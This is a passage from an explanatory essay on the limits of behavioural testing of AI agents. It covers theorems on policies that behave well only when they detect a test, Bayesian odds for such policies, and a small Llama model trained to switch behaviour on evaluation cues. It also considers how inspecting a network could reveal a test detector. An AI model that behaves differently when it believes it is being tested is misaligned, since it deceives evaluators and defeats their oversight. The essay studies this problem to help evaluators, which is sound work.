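| Pressure is 1 in 90% of a new population, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| The AI pursues a proxy that is satisfied in at least 90% of good outcomes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The AI pursues a proxy with no known relation to good outcomes | −1 | −1 |

The last row matters most for an agent that may have learned the wrong goal. The main theorem assumes that the observer knows what the agent maximises. If the agent has adopted a proxy and the observer knows nothing about how that proxy relates to the intended outcome, the observer can't use the training data to rule out anything the agent might do. Amin and Singh infer the agent's goal by assuming that it understands its environment, while Bellot and colleagues study its beliefs by assuming that they know its goal. Someone testing a trained agent usually can't be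 sure of either assumption.

### A policy that can detect a test

More environments help only if the agent pursues the same goal in all of them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers agents that may behave differently when they notice signs of a test. He uses the term *normative indistinguishability* for different hypotheses about an agent's alignment that predict exactly the same observations for the evaluator. His theorem makes three assumptions:

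1. The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of interaction histories.
2. The hypotheses under consideration include policies that can respond to a signal correlated with being tested.
3. At least two hypotheses predict the same behaviour throughout the tested histories but different behaviour elsewhere.

A behavioural test confined to those histories therefore cannot determine which of these two hypotheses is true. The probability of any test record depends on the evaluator's moves, the signal the agent receives and the agent's actions. The hypotheses predict the same actions and don't differ in the other two factors, so each possible record has the same probability under both, and no analysis of the records can do better than guessing.

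This result depends on its assumptions, and Santos-Grueiro says it is not a universal impossibility result. He suggests that identification might be possible if the agent belonged to a very restricted class, such as policies with no memory. He also does not claim that good behaviour implies deception or that tests are useless.

One objection is that the theorem only restates a limit that applies to all finite data. The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. For example, "towards the coin" and "towards anything round and yellow" would satisfy that assumption in corridors with no other yellow objects. The proof would also work without any signal of being tested. Santos-Grueiro accepts that this kind of underdetermination is familiar in statistics and philosophy of science, but replies that testing an AI model is different because the test itself can affect the behaviour it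 measures.

The objection is right about the logic of the theorem, but the reply is right that the two cases differ in practice. A tester can add a yellow ball to check whether an agent is following yellow objects, but can't check whether an agent seeks coins only during tests by building another test that it recognises. In Amin and Singh's terms, the experimenter can't place such an agent in the state "not being tested". This makes the ambiguity much harder to remove, but not impossible, because the agent may not recognise a well-disguised test, and the tester may be able to examine records of its ordinary work.

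Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with a simulated 10-by-10 grid where an agent must avoid lava. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. He compared a policy that avoids lava everywhere with one that takes a risky shortcut whenever there are few guardrails. In 100,000 episodes each under test conditions, the first policy failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When half the layouts had no guardrails, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%. A tester could have found the problem by removing the guardrails, so the example is more like moving the coin than like an agent that recognises tests in general.

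His paper also gives a bound that adds more than the theorem does, because it relates differences in behaviour to how much the agent can learn about its situation. Let $\mathbf R$ be either "test" or "real use", each with probability one half, and let $Z$ now be everything the agent observes. The mutual information $I(Z;\mathbf R)$ measures how much those observations reveal about which it is. If $\pi_E$ and $\pi_D$ are the agent's distributions of actions in tests and in real use, then the total variation distance between them, $\mathrm{TV}$, satisfies

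$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_E,\pi_D)\le\sqrt{2\,I(Z;\mathbf R)}.$$

This distance is the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any set of actions. Suppose the agent's observations amount to a hint about which situation it is in, and the hint is right 60% of the time. The mutual information is then about 0.02 nats, so the rate of any misbehaviour can differ by at most about 20 percentage points. If the hint is right 90% of the time, the limit is about 86 points. Making tests more like real use therefore limits how misleading they can be, whatever the agent's goals are. But $Z$ includes the task itself, so unusual tasks may give the agent strong evidence that it is being tested, even if nothing in them mentions testing.

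### What success at many goals implies

Some theorems show that an agent's behaviour can reveal what it has learned. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve enough different goals must have learned how its environment works. People use the term "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$.

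Their agents receive a goal as an instruction. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of steps in the longest sequence. Suppose that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Then an observer can work out each transition probability from the agent's policy, with an error of at most

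$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\left(1-P_{ss'}(a)\right)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In this method, the observer has the agent bet on what will happen, and doesn't need to look inside its network. For example, in a slippery corridor, stepping right sometimes leaves the agent where it was. The observer gives the agent a goal that involves pressing one of two buttons and then trying to step right 100 times. The first button achieves the goal if at most 60 of those steps work, and the second if more than 60 do. A competent agent usually chooses the likelier option. The observer repeats this with other thresholds, and the threshold at which the agent switches buttons shows roughly how often stepping right works.

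For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. The proof requires an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and rules that don't change over time. The agent must also see the current state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to environments that the agent sees only partly and to agents that choose at random. For these agents, it requires $\delta$ to be below one half and gives a less accurate estimate.

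Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The theorem does not guarantee that an agent has accurate knowledge of rare events, since it can perform well on most goals without learning their exact probabilities. An agent that only has to achieve immediate results may not need a world model at all. The researchers prove that nobody could recover any of the transition probabilities from the policy of an optimal agent of this kind.

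The observer supplies the goals in this theorem, so it cannot be used to find out which goal an agent has. Richens and colleagues describe it as completing a set of three methods. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model, and their method infers a world model from a policy and a goal. The theorem does not cover a CoinRun agent, because that agent takes no instructions. Even an agent with a perfect world model can have a bad goal, since it could use the same knowledge of a maze to reach the cheese or the corner.

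The theorem can still help explain a failure. If an agent goes to the wrong place, but its choices on other goals show that it has learned where each route leads, it is less likely to have failed because it hadn't learned the maze. This evidence is only indirect, because the theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

Knowing the transition probabilities also doesn't ensure that an agent can cope with a changed environment. Richens and colleagues point out that these probabilities may not be enough to determine which of two variables, observed at the same moment, causes the other. They conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Likewise, the medical AI could know perfectly how each treatment worked in training and still not know what will happen when a drug controls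 blood pressure.

### Weighing the explanations that remain

Even when a test can't prove which policy an agent has, the results can make some explanations more probable than others. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. If $H$ is a hypothesis and $D$ is the data,

$$P(H\mid D)\propto P(D\mid H)\,P(H).$$

The prior $P(H)$ is the probability of the hypothesis before the test, and the likelihood $P(D\mid H)$ is the probability of the results if the hypothesis is true.

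In a constructed example, a tester considers three explanations for an agent's good training record: it seeks the coin, it goes right, or it seeks the coin only when tested and otherwise goes right. (Unlike the agents in CoinRun, this one can recognise tests.) The tester gives these explanations prior probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, respectively. On test levels where the coin has been moved, an agent that seeks the coin, whether always or only when tested, succeeds with probability 0.95. An agent that always goes right succeeds with probability 0.2, by running into the coin on its way.

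| Successes in a row | "Coin" | "Right" | "Coin only when tested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 1 | 69.8% | 14.7% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 79.0% | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 81.2% | 0.8% | 18.0% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 0.03% | 18.2% |

Each success multiplies the odds of "coin" over "right" by 0.95/0.2, or 4.75, so three successes nearly eliminate "right". But the odds of "coin" over "coin only when tested" start at 0.45/0.10, or 4.5 to 1, and each success multiplies them by 0.95/0.95, or 1, so no number of successes changes them. The probability of "coin only when tested" rises from 10% to about 18%, because it gains a share of what "right" loses.

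If moved coins are common in real use, the remaining uncertainty lowers the success rate the tester should expect there to about $0.818\times0.95+0.182\times0.2$, or 81%, even after many successful tests. More successes of the same kind can't raise this estimate, although the tester would expect 95% from the agent's test record alone.

The odds stay fixed only because this agent always recognises a test. If it instead recognised 90% of tests, independently each time, and moved right in the others, it would succeed in 87.5% of tests, compared with 95% for an agent that always seeks the coin. If the agent being tested does always seek the coin, the odds in favour of that explanation would typically reach 99 to 1 after about 100 tests. Eight or nine tests would typically be enough if the test-recognising agent could recognise only half of all tests. Disguising tests better therefore helps far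 more than running more tests that the agent recognises. This calculation would be too optimistic if the agent failed to recognise the same few kinds of test every time, because the results would then not be independent.

Bayes' rule divides probability only among the explanations on the tester's list. This list omits "towards anything round and yellow", for instance, which would also have been consistent with every test with a moved coin.

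### What could justify the priors

Since tests the agent recognises can't change the 4.5 to 1 odds, the tester needs some other reason to believe them. One possible reason is that seeking the coin is simpler than seeking it only when tested, which also requires a way of detecting tests and something else to do the rest of the time. In the usual version of the ideal prior that Orseau and colleagues describe, each extra bit of program length halves the probability. Odds of 4.5 to 1 then correspond to only about two extra bits, while ten extra bits would give odds of about 1,000 to 1.

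Nobody can calculate these lengths for a neural network, and they may depend on what the network has already learned. An agent that sees only game images would have to develop a test detector from scratch, with no reward for doing so. A large language model that already recognises many tests might need only a small change to act on that knowledge. A prior of 0.10 may therefore be far too high for the game agent but reasonable for the language model.

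The intended goal isn't always the simplest one. "Go right" is probably simpler than "find the coin", and ordinary CoinRun training produced agents that ran past the coin.

Santos-Grueiro argues that a preference for simple solutions won't exclude policies that depend on a test signal. He used ordinary supervised training on about 1,500 examples to teach a small Llama model to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. The model gave the correct label every time on new user prompts. This shows that a network can easily learn such a policy when trained to, but it is weak evidence about how often the policy would appear without that training, which is what the prior should reflect.

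The model also hadn't learned a general idea of being tested. When the instructions were reworded with the same meaning, it gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It gave the deployment label for just one of 1,440 reworded deployment prompts. A tester would have found this switch quite easily by varying the wording.

Knowing how the agent was trained can give the tester a better prior. If the coin was always at the right-hand end, earlier CoinRun results suggest that the prior probability of "right" should be well above 0.45. If the coin was elsewhere in a few per cent of the training levels, "coin" should get more weight. Ideally, the tester would train many agents the same way and count how often each policy appears, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did for colour and shape preferences.

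Agents that behave well only when tested are much harder to count, because they pass the tests that would normally identify them. The tester would need to find cases another way, such as from records of ordinary use. Training records may also help. If graders scored everything the agent did, the reward never penalised it for behaving differently when nobody was grading. If some training rewards depended on episodes that looked exactly like ordinary use, the tester would have more reason to favour "coin".

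Inspecting the network could provide further evidence about which goal an agent learned. An agent that seeks the coin only when tested has to detect the test before deciding what to do, so its internal activity may differ from an ordinary coin-seeker's even when their actions are the same. Santos-Grueiro gives such a difference as a condition under which internal evidence could distinguish two policies that pass the same tests, but he doesn't claim that current tools can do this reliably.

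Suppose, for illustration, that an inspection method finds a test detector influencing the agent's choices in 80% of agents that seek the coin only when tested, and wrongly reports one in 10% of agents that always seek the coin. If the method finds no detector, the odds in favour of "coin" rise from 4.5 to about 20 to 1. If it finds one, they fall to about 0.56 to 1, and "coin only when tested" becomes the more likely explanation. The tester would learn more from either result than from any number of tests that the agent recognises.

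Nobody yet knows the error rates for inspections of real networks. An inspection could miss a test detector, just as Hilton and colleagues' analysis missed some of the ways their CoinRun agent detected buzzsaws, so a tester should raise the odds only modestly when an inspection finds nothing. Inspectors could estimate their error rates by training some agents to behave differently when tested and others to behave consistently, then examining both groups without knowing which is which. But the estimates might not apply to an agent that developed a test detector on its own.
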